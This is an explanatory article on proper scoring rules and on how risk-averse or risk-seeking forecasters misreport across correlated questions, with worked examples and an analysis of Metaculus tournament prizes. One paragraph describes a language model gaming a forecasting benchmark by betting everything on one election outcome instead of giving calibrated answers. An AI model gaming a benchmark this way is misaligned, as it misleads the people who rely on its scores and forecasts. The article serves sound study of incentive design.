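# Hedging across correlated forecasting questions when scores are added up

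## Scoring one forecaster on many questions

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of a future event. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of yes is enough. Weather services, forecasting websites, experimental economists and, more recently, developers of language models collect such forecasts in bulk, score each one by a formula when the answer is known, and add up the scores. Hedging across correlated questions means misreporting a probability on one question because its answer tends to move with the forecaster's results on the others. The formulas in common use make honest reporting the best choice for a forecaster who cares only about the total score, but a forecaster who cares about something else can have a reason to hedge.

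### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best-known rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out what a grading scheme favours than to work out the weather. His remedy was a grade based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. In a simple form, with higher scores better, the quadratic score for a report r is

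S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A confident, correct forecaster scores 1 and a confident, wrong one scores 0. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way.

The other common rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln r after a yes and ln(1 − r) after a no. It is never above zero and has no lower limit, so a forecaster who rules out an event that then occurs scores minus infinity. The forecasting website Metaculus builds all its scores on this rule. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 points if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

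Suppose she believes the probability of yes is 0.8. The table gives her score for four possible reports and the average score she should expect given that belief.

| Report | Quadratic, if yes | Quadratic, if no | Quadratic, expected | Log, if yes | Log, if no | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | **0.84** | −0.22 | −1.61 | **−0.50** |
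| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.54 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 |

Under both rules, the forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting her true belief. If she believes the probability is 0.8 and reports r, her expected quadratic score is 0.8[1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2[1 − r²], which simplifies to 0.84 − (r − 0.8)². Whatever she believes, a misreport lowers this score by the square of its distance from her belief, so a small misreport lowers it very little.

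A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's own belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster placed on the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six averages 0.72 by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%.

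Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work treats the score as a penalty to minimise, while an influential older convention treats it as a reward. The choice doesn't affect which report is best if the goal flips with the sign. Multiplying the score by a positive constant or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the best report either. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, restate this equivalence and describe a broad consensus across disciplines that scoring rules for probability forecasts should be proper.

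Proper scoring rules are also used as rewards for training language models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of an open-weight model on 7,076 resolved news questions, rewarding each version with a different strictly proper rule. On 965 held-out questions, all five had better Brier scores than the untrained model, but they differed in calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities matched observed frequencies. Strictly proper rules all have the same best report, but they can affect a model differently while it is still learning to give that report.

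### Why scores are added, and what adding preserves

One score says little about one forecaster. In the table, the reckless report of 0.99 does best whenever the answer is yes, which happens four times in five. Only over many questions does luck begin to wash out. Brier illustrated his rule with ten forecasts of rain. The forecaster's average penalty was 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who had repeated the observed frequency of 30% every time. (Brier counted the squared gap for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of the one-number version.)

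When the set of questions is fixed, averaging scores creates the same incentives as summing them, because the average is a constant multiple of the sum. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by a weighted sum of scores. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training a language-model forecasting agent to maximize expected reward summed over all its forecast dates.

The expected value of the total score, T, is the sum of the expected scores on the separate questions, whether or not the questions are related.

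Two questions are correlated for a forecaster if learning the answer to one would change her probability for the other. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) write in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, "Swing states tend to swing in the same direction." A national mood shifts every race a little, and local issues shift neighbouring races together. Suppose she gives the same party a 0.8 chance in each of two neighbouring states and reports 0.8 for both. Her probability that the party wins both is 0.64 if she thinks the states are independent, but it might be 0.75 if she thinks they move together.

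| Party wins | Total quadratic score | Probability, independent | Probability, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | 1.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Exactly one | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The expected total is 1.68 in both columns, but correlation widens the spread. The worst result becomes almost four times as likely, and the standard deviation of the total rises from 0.34 to 0.44. Frongillo and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Witkowski and others, state the general result that the expected average quadratic score depends on the events only through each event's own probability, regardless of how the events are correlated.

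A forecaster who wants the highest expected total therefore gives her honest probability on every question, even when the outcomes are correlated. If she shades her answer on one state, her expected score there falls by the square of the shading, and no answer on the other state can make up the loss.

This argument holds only if the total is a sum in which the score on each question does not depend on the answers to the others. Organisers can break that condition by accident. Meteorologists often convert the Brier score into a "skill score" by dividing it by the score of a reference forecast. If they calculate the reference from how often the event occurred in the same sample, every outcome affects the weight of every forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that such a skill score is proper only in the limit of a very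 large sample.

### When a point is not always worth the same

Forecasters usually care about the money, prize or rank that their total score T brings them, rather than about T itself. For a model in training, the payoff is the signal that the training procedure derives from the score. The payoff function u converts T into the payoff. If u is linear, a constant plus a fixed positive multiple of T, then maximising the expected payoff also maximises the expected total, so honest forecasts remain optimal.

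A payoff function is concave if each extra point adds less than the one before, as with a bonus that levels off near a ceiling, and convex if each extra point adds more. Suppose a forecaster can choose between a certain total score T of 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 2. The certain total gives a payoff of 1 under both √T, which is concave, and T², which is convex, but the coin flip gives an average payoff of 0.71 under √T and 2 under T². A forecaster with a concave payoff is risk-averse and will give up some expected score for a steadier total, while one with a convex payoff is risk-seeking and will give up expected score for a more variable one. Many actual rewards are concave, convex, or a mix of the two. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the squared total, and *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes most real-world forecasting settings as competitions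 with prizes only for the highest ranks.

A curved payoff can distort a forecast even when there is only one question, an effect known here as own-question distortion. *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of lecture slides on eliciting beliefs, offers a subject $100 if an event happens, $100 if it does not, or $75 for certain. Someone who values money linearly takes the $75 whenever her probability for the event is between 25% and 75%. A risk-averse person takes it over a wider range of beliefs and a risk-seeking person over a narrower one, so an experimenter can't infer what either believes from the choice alone. A proper scoring rule is in effect a long menu of such bets and has the same weakness. Under the quadratic score, a risk-averse forecaster shifts her report towards 0.5, which earns 0.75 whether or not the event happens.

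### Using one answer to insure another

Correlation between questions gives forecasters another reason to misreport. Suppose a risk-averse forecaster has given high probabilities on ten questions, and she will score well on all of them if a party wins the northern of two states. She thinks the party has a 0.8 chance of winning there. She puts its chance in the southern state at 0.5 overall, but at 0.6 if it wins the north and 0.1 if it loses the north.

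An honest forecast of 0.5 on the south earns 0.75 whether or not the party wins there, so she has no reason to change it for the sake of that question alone. Reporting 0.4 instead would lose her 0.11 points if the party wins the south and gain her 0.09 if it does not. On average, she would lose 0.03 points if the north goes her way and gain 0.07 if it goes wrong and her other ten scores fall sharply. Her expected total would drop by 0.01, the square of the 0.1 change in her forecast, but she would lose less overall, on average, when the north goes wrong.

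Whether she should shade her forecast as a hedge depends on how much more she values a point in the bad outcome than in the good one. She has to value it about 1.7 times as much to justify a shade of ten percentage points, but only 1.06 times as much for a shade of one percentage point, because the expected score she gives up shrinks with the square of the shade while the protection shrinks only in proportion to it. So even a slightly curved payoff makes some dishonesty worthwhile. The best amount depends on her beliefs, reweighted by how much she values a point in each outcome.

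A risk-seeking forecaster in the same position would instead report a probability above 0.5, so that it scores well on the south when it scores well on the north. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a language model answers many questions about US politics that depend on one evenly balanced presidential election. If the model picks a winner and makes every forecast as if that guess were correct, it does extremely well half the time and fails completely the other half, which gives it a much better chance of topping a benchmark than calibrated answers would.

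Economists encountered the insurance version in laboratory games, where subjects often earn money both for their own moves and for accurately predicting other people's. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, explain that a risk-averse player may cooperate because she expects others to cooperate, then state a pessimistic belief that pays her if they don't. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, extended the theory to all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse people. They found that reports become biased when payments grow, when the forecaster has a financial stake in the event, and when she can offset her prediction with another action. For the forecaster above, the ten northern questions are a financial stake in the southern result.

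In the published version of their study, Blanco and colleagues concluded that hedging is not a major problem unless opportunities for it are very prominent, but that many subjects hedge when the opportunities are transparent and the incentives strong.

### Three meanings of "hedging"

The word causes confusion because neighbouring fields use it differently. In weather forecasting, following a definition that Jolliffe and Stephenson trace to Murphy and Epstein in 1967, a forecaster hedges whenever her stated probability differs from her belief, for any reason at all. (There is an even looser usage, which Laurie Wilson describes, where hedging is merely giving a probability instead of a flat yes or no. By that standard every forecast discussed here is a hedge.)

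In tournament theory, hedging is a response to rivals. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a strong forecaster who moves her reports towards those of weaker competitors, accepting a lower expected score to protect a lead. The paper compares her to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead. The events in its model are independent, so she would hedge in this way even if the questions were uncorrelated.

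A cross-question hedge is a misreport on one question that the forecaster makes because its outcome is correlated with her score on others. This is narrower than the meteorologists' notion of hedging, and it doesn't require rival forecasters. The southern forecast of 0.4 is an example, but a risk-averse shift towards 0.5 on a single question is not. Meteorologists would call both hedging, and the two can easily occur together in real data.

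Anyone designing or judging a reward based on summed scores first needs to know whether honest answers are still optimal under its payoff function and, if not, how far and in which direction a forecaster would shift their answers. That depends on how a tournament converts totals into prizes, or on what a training procedure does to an AI forecaster's scores before the model learns from them. If honesty is not optimal, which reward rules make it optimal again when the questions are correlated? Can an organiser still identify the best forecaster when dozens of answers depend on a single event? And how could anyone tell a hedge from an honest mistake using only a record of forecasts and outcomes?

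## Checking whether honest answers still pay

Let Y_k be 1 if the answer to question k is yes and 0 if it is no. Suppose a forecaster with the payoff u(T) believes the answer is yes with probability p_k and reports r_k. A short calculation gives her best report, and honest reporting is still optimal if that report equals p_k on every question.

### The tilted probability

As the report r rises, the quadratic score, 1 − (r − y)², changes at the rate 2(y − r). The log score changes at the rate 1/r after a yes and −1/(1 − r) after a no, which is (y − r)/[r(1 − r)] in both cases. Both rates are (y − r) times a positive factor that doesn't depend on the outcome.

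Every smooth proper score for a yes-or-no question has this form. Armantier and Treich write such a score in terms of a single convex function g: the forecaster receives g(r) + (1 − r)g′(r) after a yes and g(r) − r g′(r) after a no. The derivatives are (1 − r)g″(r) and −r g″(r), so

dS/dr = (y − r) g″(r)

with g″(r) positive. For the quadratic score g″ is 2, and for the log score it is 1/[r(1 − r)].

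The forecaster wants to maximise E[u(T)], her expected payoff. Let u′(T) be the slope of the payoff function, which is the value of one extra point when her total is T. Raising r_k slightly changes her payoff by u′(T)(Y_k − r_k)g″(r_k). At an interior maximum the average of this quantity is zero. The factor g″(r_k) is the same in every outcome and drops out, leaving

r_k = E[u′(T) Y_k] / E[u′(T)] = p_k + Cov(u′(T), Y_k) / E[u′(T)]

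This is the tilted probability. We calculate it by listing every combination of answers, multiplying her probability for each combination by the value of a point to her in that combination, rescaling the results so that they sum to one, and adding up the results for combinations in which the answer to question k is yes. If points tend to be worth more to her when the answer is yes, the covariance on the right is positive and she reports a higher probability than she believes, whereas she reports a lower one if points tend to be worth more when the answer is no.

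The total T depends on her reports, so finding the best ones means solving an equation for each question simultaneously. Checking whether honest reports are best is easier, because it only requires calculating the tilted probabilities once, with the honest probabilities put into T, and comparing the two sets. If they differ on a question, she can raise her expected payoff by moving that report slightly from the honest probability toward the tilted one. With a concave payoff and quadratic or log scores, her expected payoff is jointly concave in her reports, so a solution of the equations is also her best set of reports.

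### Shading on a single question

With only one question, T is the score on that question. A risk-averse forecaster values a point more in the outcome where she scores worse, so she changes her report to score higher in that outcome and lower in the other. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) proved in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that under any smooth proper score that treats yes and no alike, she reports a probability between her belief and 0.5. The more risk-averse she is, the closer her report is to 0.5, but she reports exactly 0.5 only if that is her belief.

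*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst who thinks a project has a 0.75 chance of success receives a payment of 100 times the quadratic score. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it, so honesty isn't always optimal. If the analyst's utility is instead −exp(−2T), where T is the score before multiplying by 100, the analyst prefers 0.75 to 0.5 but prefers 0.636 to both.

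The shading has a simple formula when the forecaster receives b times the log score and has the payoff function u(x) = −exp(−αx), where a larger α means more risk aversion. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's solution amounts to dividing the log-odds of her belief by 1 + αb to get her report. If αb is 1, a belief of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes a report of 0.667 (2 to 1), and a belief of 0.99 becomes a report of 0.909.

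Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, calculated the size of this effect for exponential payoffs, on a scale where an even forecast scores 0 and a certain, correct one scores 1. The forecaster's risk tolerance R is the reciprocal of the α above, and she is roughly indifferent to a coin flip between gaining R and losing R/2. The largest shading was about 0.20 when R was 1 and less than 0.04 when R was 10. Bickel concluded that a nonlinear payoff causes relatively little misreporting, and that the log score usually suffers least from it. This is reassuring for a single question with modest stakes, but much less so for a sum of a hundred questions, where the total can swing by many times the score on any one of them.

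When a question has more than two possible answers, the forecaster brings the ratios between her probabilities closer to one, but doesn't necessarily move each probability towards an equal share. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, a forecaster with beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 reports 0.347 for the first answer, past the equal share of one third. The wording of a question can also affect whether she reports honestly. A risk-averse forecaster who thinks three candidates are equally likely to win will say so if asked about all three, but will misreport if asked only whether the first will win.

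### Money that rides on the same event

The result that a risk-averse forecaster shades her reports towards 0.5 assumes that she has nothing else at stake. Armantier and Treich add a bonus that she receives if the event occurs. The bonus makes her better off in that case, so an extra point is worth less to her there and she lowers her report. Under the quadratic score, if the bonus is half the maximum score, she shades towards 0.25 instead of 0.5 and is honest only when her belief is 0, 0.25 or 1. If the bonus is as large as the maximum score, she understates every probability except 0 and 1.

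In an experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, 301 current and former students forecast rolls of two ten-sided dice. The odds were known, so the experimenters could compare the reported probabilities with the true ones. Bonuses of half and twice the maximum score payment significantly lowered the reported probabilities, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people, though the sizes of the drops did not match the theory perfectly.

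The scores on correlated questions work like such a bonus, except that the forecaster also chooses those reports and so can change its size.

The problem is more serious when a forecaster can also bet on the event. Suppose each unit she stakes returns a profit of k if the event occurs. She raises her stake until the expected benefit of one more unit is zero, which happens when k × p × u′(after a yes) = (1 − p) × u′(after a no). Rearranging gives a tilted probability of 1/(1 + k), so her best forecast is the probability implied by the betting odds. Armantier and Treich show that this holds over a range of beliefs, as long as she wants to bet some of her money but not all of it. Within that range, her report does not depend on her belief. The most extreme distortions in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988, reprinted 2012) also occur in an example with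 a market at equilibrium. This is a serious concern for an organiser whose forecasters trade in prediction markets on the same events.

### When honesty survives

If the payoff is linear, u′(T) is the same in every outcome and cancels from the tilted probability, leaving p_k however the questions are correlated. The payoff only has to be linear over the totals the forecaster could reach, honestly or by misreporting, so a cap on a bonus doesn't distort her reports if she can't reach it.

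Weighting the questions does no harm either, provided that the organiser fixes the weights in advance. A fixed weight only multiplies the rate at which the score changes with the report, so it drops out just as g″ did. This fails if the weight depends on how the questions resolve, and the report is then distorted even when the payoff is linear. In the earlier example of the northern and southern states, the party has a 0.8 chance of winning the north, and its chance in the south is 0.6 if it wins the north and 0.1 if it loses, so the honest forecast for the south is 0.5. If the organiser doubles the weight of the southern question whenever the party loses the north, a forecaster who cares only about her expected total instead reports (0.48 + 2 × 0.02)/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or 0.433, for the south.

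Exponential payoffs, u(T) = −exp(−aT), give partial protection. The total T is a sum of the scores on each question, so the value of an extra point is a product with one factor per question. If the questions are independent, the factors for the other questions cancel from the numerator and denominator of the tilted probability. The forecaster still shades each answer, but by exactly as much as if that question were the only one.

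*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) places this in a more general theory. A forecaster's certainty equivalent is the sure total that she would value as much as her uncertain one. With an exponential payoff, the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent scores is the sum of their certainty equivalents. The paper also restates the converse, which is well known in economics. Someone who maximises expected utility and whose choices never respond to independent background risks must have constant absolute risk aversion, which means an exponential payoff or, as its limiting case, a linear one.

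Other concave payoffs can make even independent questions interact. Suppose the payoff is the natural logarithm of the total quadratic score. A forecaster who believes 0.8 on a single question reports 0.695. If a second question is added, on the toss of a fair coin, she reports 0.5 on it and receives 0.75 points whichever way the coin lands. Her first report then rises to 0.741, because the extra points make her less averse to a given gamble. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove more generally that adding a constant to the score reduces shading if the forecaster's absolute risk aversion falls as her total grows, increases it if her risk aversion rises, and leaves it unchanged for an exponential payoff. Since these interactions require no correlation, they are not cross-question hedges, nor are they own-question distortion in the strict sense.

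Independence also has to hold for the whole set of questions, and checking them in pairs can miss a problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 0.8 chance of winning in each of two states, and a large national polling error in either direction a 0.5 chance. Her conditional beliefs are as follows.

| | Party wins both | Party wins exactly one | Party wins neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large polling error | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
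| No large error | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Every pair of questions is independent here. The party's chance in each state is 0.8 with or without a large polling error, and the two states' results are independent overall. But a large error makes the results move together, which widens the spread of her scores on them. If her payoff is −exp(−2T) and she honestly forecasts 0.8 for both states under quadratic scoring, she does best to report 0.525 for a large error, because this earns her more points in the case where her other scores are riskier. Mu and colleagues state that expected value is the only monotone summary of a risky amount that adds up across variables that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. So a designer who doesn't know how forecasters expect the questions to move together can rely only on a linear payoff.

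### Two states worked in full

The forecaster in the example of the northern and southern states now has quadratic scores and the payoff −exp(−2T). This payoff makes her noticeably risk-averse. She would be about indifferent between accepting and declining a coin flip that either gains her half a point or loses her a quarter of a point.

If she is honest, she scores 0.75 on the south whether the party wins or loses there, so her total is 1.71 if it wins the north and 1.11 if it loses. An extra point is worth about 3.3 times as much to her after a loss in the north, since exp(2 × 0.6) ≈ 3.3. Weighting her beliefs accordingly gives tilted probabilities of 0.546 for the north and 0.373 for the south. Both differ from her beliefs, so she does better by misreporting on both questions. But she should misreport by less than these figures suggest, because as she moves her answers towards them, the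 gap between her good and bad totals narrows, and so does the gap in what a point is worth.

Solving the two equations together gives best reports of 0.678 for the north and 0.465 for the south. The table shows how the total changes and lists the tilted probabilities at those reports.

| Party wins | Belief | Total, honest reports | Total, best reports | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
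| Both states | 0.48 | 1.71 | 1.61 | 0.429 |
| North only | 0.32 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 0.249 |
| South only | 0.02 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.036 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.286 |

The tilted probabilities of the first two rows sum to 0.678, and those of the first and third rows sum to 0.465, which confirms the solution.

If she faced each question separately, she would report 0.670 on the north and exactly 0.5 on the south. So almost all of her misreport on the north would occur even if it were the only question. She misreports on the south only to hedge across the two questions. The next table compares reporting honestly, shading only the northern report, and giving the best pair of reports.

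| North | South | Expected total | Variance of total | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.5900 | 0.0576 | 1.519 |
| 0.670 | 0.500 | 1.5730 | 0.0184 | 1.552 |
| 0.678 | 0.465 | 1.5739 | 0.0175 | 1.554 |

Compared with honest reporting, the best pair of reports lowers her expected score by 0.016 points and cuts the variance by 70%. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that misreporting on the south gives her a higher expected total and a lower variance than reporting honestly there. It lowers her expected score on the south by 0.0012 points, but it also hedges against a bad score on the north, so she can report more accurately on the north and recover 0.0021 points. An organiser gets a slightly better northern forecast and a worse southern one.

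In this case, the hedge raises her certainty equivalent by only 0.002 points, compared with 0.033 from shading her forecast for the north. The hedge matters more when she can't revise the forecast she is hedging. If she has already submitted an honest 0.8 for the north, her best report on the south falls to 0.435. If she has submitted ten such forecasts of 0.8 that all depend on the north, it falls to 0.24.

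Adding more northern questions would barely lower her report for the south. With ten forecasts at risk, she cares almost only about outcomes in which the party loses the north, and in those she gives it a 0.1 chance of winning the south. She therefore answers as if she knew the party had lost the north, and ordinary risk aversion raises her report from 0.1 to 0.24.

Reversing the correlation reverses the hedge in the south. Suppose the party has a 0.4 chance in the south if it wins the north and a 0.9 chance if it loses, so that its overall chance there is still 0.5. The best southern report becomes 0.535, while the northern report stays at 0.678. The expected total and variance do not change.

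### From two questions to a hundred

Listing every combination of answers soon becomes impossible, since twenty yes-or-no questions already have over a million. Quadratic scores allow a shortcut if we assume the forecaster maximises her expected total minus a/2 times its variance, where a again measures risk aversion. Mu and colleagues note that an exponential payoff reduces to this kind of trade-off between mean and variance when the total is normally distributed. The trade-off is also a reasonable approximation when risk aversion is mild, or when there are many questions and no single event dominates.

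The quadratic score can be written as 1 − r² + (2r − 1)Y, so the outcome of question j moves her total by 2r_j − 1. Her best reports then satisfy

r_k = p_k − a × Σ_j (2r_j − 1) Cov(Y_j, Y_k)

where the sum runs over all the questions, including k itself. The term for question k is the own-question distortion, which pulls the report towards 0.5. The other terms are the cross-question hedges. These are ordinary linear equations that a spreadsheet can solve. For the two states, with a equal to 2, they give 0.689 and 0.470, close to the exact answers of 0.678 and 0.465.

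The formula also shows that a question she answers at 0.5 creates no reason to hedge elsewhere, because her score on it is the same either way. Confident answers create the strongest reason to hedge. The direction of the hedge depends on the sign of the correlation and on whether her other answers are above or below 0.5. If the party were likely to lose the north instead of winning it, the same positive correlation would lead her to overstate its chances in the south.

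Mild risk aversion can matter a lot when there are many correlated questions. Suppose a is 0.1, which makes the forecaster roughly indifferent to a coin flip between gaining ten points and losing five. Suppose also that her probability is 0.8 on every question. The table gives her best report on each.

| Number of questions | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 between every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
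| 10 | 0.791 | 0.768 |
| 100 | 0.791 | 0.651 |

When the questions are independent, the forecaster's answers stay within a percentage point of her actual belief, however many questions there are. With a hundred correlated questions, she understates her belief by 15 percentage points on every one, and almost all of that is due to hedging across questions. To someone reading her forecasts, this would look like ordinary underconfidence.

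One response is to apply the same payoff function to the average score instead of the sum. With a hundred questions, this divides the effective risk aversion by a hundred, and the report on the correlated questions returns to 0.797. Kadane and Winkler proved a related result for a single event. As the payment from a scoring rule shrinks towards zero, the best report approaches the forecaster's true belief, provided she has no other stake in the event. If she does have one, money is still worth more to her in some outcomes than in others, however small the payment.

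Smaller payments do not always reduce the shading, though. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that scaling the score has no effect on a forecaster with constant relative risk aversion, such as one whose payoff is the logarithm or square root of the score. If her relative risk aversion falls as payments rise, paying less makes the shading worse. In Armantier and Treich's experiment, by contrast, subjects' distortions were significantly larger when payments were multiplied by ten. Hypothetical payments produced less biased but noisier answers. An organiser who knows the payoff function exactly can also transform the payment to cancel the function's curvature.

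### Convex payoffs need a different check

Risk-seeking forecasters report more extreme probabilities even on a single question. If the forecaster of the two states has the mildly convex payoff exp(T), her best reports are 0.909 for the north and 0.598 for the south. She would still report 0.5 for the south if it were the only question.

When the payoff is more convex, the tilted-probability equation can identify the wrong answer. An example is a single question with a belief of 0.5, a quadratic score and a payoff of exp(3T). Reporting 0.5 satisfies the equation, because the score is 0.75 either way and a point is worth the same after a yes as after a no. But 0.5 is a local minimum of the expected payoff. Reporting either 0.93 or 0.07 has an expected payoff of 10.6, compared with 9.5 for reporting 0.5. With a payoff of exp(aT), honesty is no longer the best strategy on this question once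 a exceeds 2.

Bickel's condition for an interior maximum leads to the same conclusion, that a maximum of this kind survives only if the taste for risk is mild enough. (His accompanying sentence asks for a forecaster who is "sufficiently risk preferring", which gets the inequality backwards.)

The best report can also be 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8, and her bonus is proportional to how far her quadratic score exceeds 0.9, with no bonus below that. If the event happens, her score exceeds 0.9 by 0.06 if she honestly reports 0.8, and by 0.10 if she reports 1. If it doesn't happen, neither report earns a bonus, so she loses nothing by reporting 1. A report of 0 also satisfies the tilted-probability equation, but its expected bonus is only a quarter of that from reporting 1.

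When any part of the payoff function is convex, the reliable check is to calculate the expected payoff directly for a range of reports, including 0 and 1, varying the answers to correlated questions together. Squared and winner-take-all prizes both require this check. Monroe and colleagues observe that under a winner-take-all prize, an extreme report can raise the chance of winning while lowering the average score.

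## Checking the prize rule of a forecasting tournament

In a Metaculus tournament, a forecaster's peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between her log score and the other entrants' log scores, so the peer scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus multiplies each of her peer scores by the question's weight and adds them up. The total, T, determines her rank and her prize. Her share of the prize pool is proportional to T² if T is positive, and she wins nothing otherwise. This payoff is convex in T, so a forecaster who only wants money should value variance in T.

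### Why Metaculus squares the total

Sylvain announced the rule in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* with an example of five forecasters competing for $1,000. Three of them finish with 1,200, 600 and 300 points and win $762, $190 and $48. The other two have negative totals and win nothing.

Prizes proportional to T would have kept honest answers optimal for anyone sure of a positive total. Metaculus considered this rule and rejected it because it spreads the money too thinly (Sylvain, *New Tournament Scoring*). When Metaculus recalculated past tournaments, squaring T gave the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%. The rule then in force had given them 41% and 61%, and had sometimes given one person more than 90%. Squaring also rewards early entry, since someone who joins halfway and earns half the points gets a quarter of the prize. A question that everyone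 answers alike adds nothing to anyone's peer score, so easy questions don't affect the prizes.

Metaculus compared the candidate rules on five criteria, which did not include honest reporting. It addresses honest reporting in its Scores FAQ, where it describes the method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. Metaculus typically changes a question's weight when the question is highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

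### How much a large number of questions helps

The tilted-probability formula gives a quick test of that claim. Under a squared payoff, the value of an extra point is proportional to T, so the first estimate of the misreport on question k is

Cov(T, Y_k) / E[T]

This ignores the floor at zero and the effect of rivals' totals, which I take up below in turn.

Suppose a forecaster believes 0.6 on every question and the rest of the field says 0.5. An honest answer earns her 18.2 points after a yes and loses her 22.3 after a no, for an average gain of 2.01 points. If the questions are independent, only her score on question k varies with Y_k, so the covariance between her total score and Y_k is 0.6 × 0.4 × 40.5, or 9.7 points. Dividing this by her expected total over m questions, 2.01m, gives a misreport of about 4.83/m, or 0.016 for 300 questions. Solving the full equations, which let her other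 answers change too, gives a report of about 0.62 on each question.

So the claim holds up here, but the number of questions matters only through her expected total. For a single independent question, the first estimate is

100 × p(1 − p) × (her log-odds − the field's average log-odds) / her expected total

In one of its tournaments for AI forecasters, Metaculus paid the top entrant $4,477 for 3,833 points. Someone expecting a total like that would shift an answer of 0.6 by only 0.0025 if the field were at 0.5. A forecaster with a smaller advantage over the field has more reason to misreport. If she believes 0.55 instead of 0.6 on each of 300 questions, her expected total falls to a quarter and the first estimate doubles to 0.033.

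The formula also shows that she shifts her report away from the field's forecast, though not necessarily towards 0 or 1. If she believes the probability is 0.6 on one question where everyone else reports 0.8, and she expects a total of 604 points, she reports about 0.56.

The floor at zero matters little to the forecaster with 300 independent questions. Her total has a mean of 604 points and a standard deviation of 344, so it is negative about 4% of the time. The floor matters much more to a forecaster who expects to finish near or below zero, because she has little to lose and can win money only if her total is unusually high. Honest answers may be nearly worthless to her. Metaculus has raised the floor slightly by no longer paying prizes below $50.

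A very successful forecaster has the opposite incentive because the prize pool is fixed. If T is her total and R is the sum of her rivals' squared totals, her share is T²/(T² + R). With R held constant, this curve is convex until she holds a quarter of the pool and concave after that. The forecaster who won $762 in the example above would therefore have had reason to make her total less variable. Most winners would not, because the best forecaster's share averaged 21% in the recalculated tournaments.

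### Questions that move together

Now suppose the 300 questions are copies of one question. If the answer is yes, the forecaster who honestly reports 0.6 wins a prize with 5,470 points. If it is no, her total is negative and she wins nothing. A higher report would increase her prize after a yes and leave it at zero after a no, so her best report is 0.999, the highest that Metaculus accepts. It multiplies her squared total after a yes by 14, and the chance of a yes is still 60%.

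A tournament of 300 copies is a caricature, but far weaker correlation is enough to break the claim. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, the first estimate of the misreport becomes

4.83 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

The second term approaches zero as the organiser adds questions, but the first does not change. For 300 questions, a correlation of only 0.01 between every pair quadruples the estimate, from 0.016 to 0.064. When ρ is 0.1, the estimate exceeds 0.4, which would take her report past 1, so the calculation has to include the floor. If she gives the same report on every question, her best report, allowing for the floor, is about 0.62 when the questions are independent and 0.66 when ρ is 0.01. When ρ is 0.1, it is between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the exact pattern of dependence.

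She can misreport in this way even on a question where she agrees with the field. Suppose she and everyone else think one question has a 50% chance of resolving yes. If she reports 0.5, her peer score on it is zero whatever the outcome, so the question alone gives her no reason to misreport. But suppose its outcome has a correlation of 0.3 with each of ten questions on which she says 0.6 and the field says 0.5. A yes then tends to come when her total is high and each point is worth more. With an expected total of about 600 points, she reports 0.55, a cross-question hedge that adds to her risk instead of reducing it.

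### What the weights can repair

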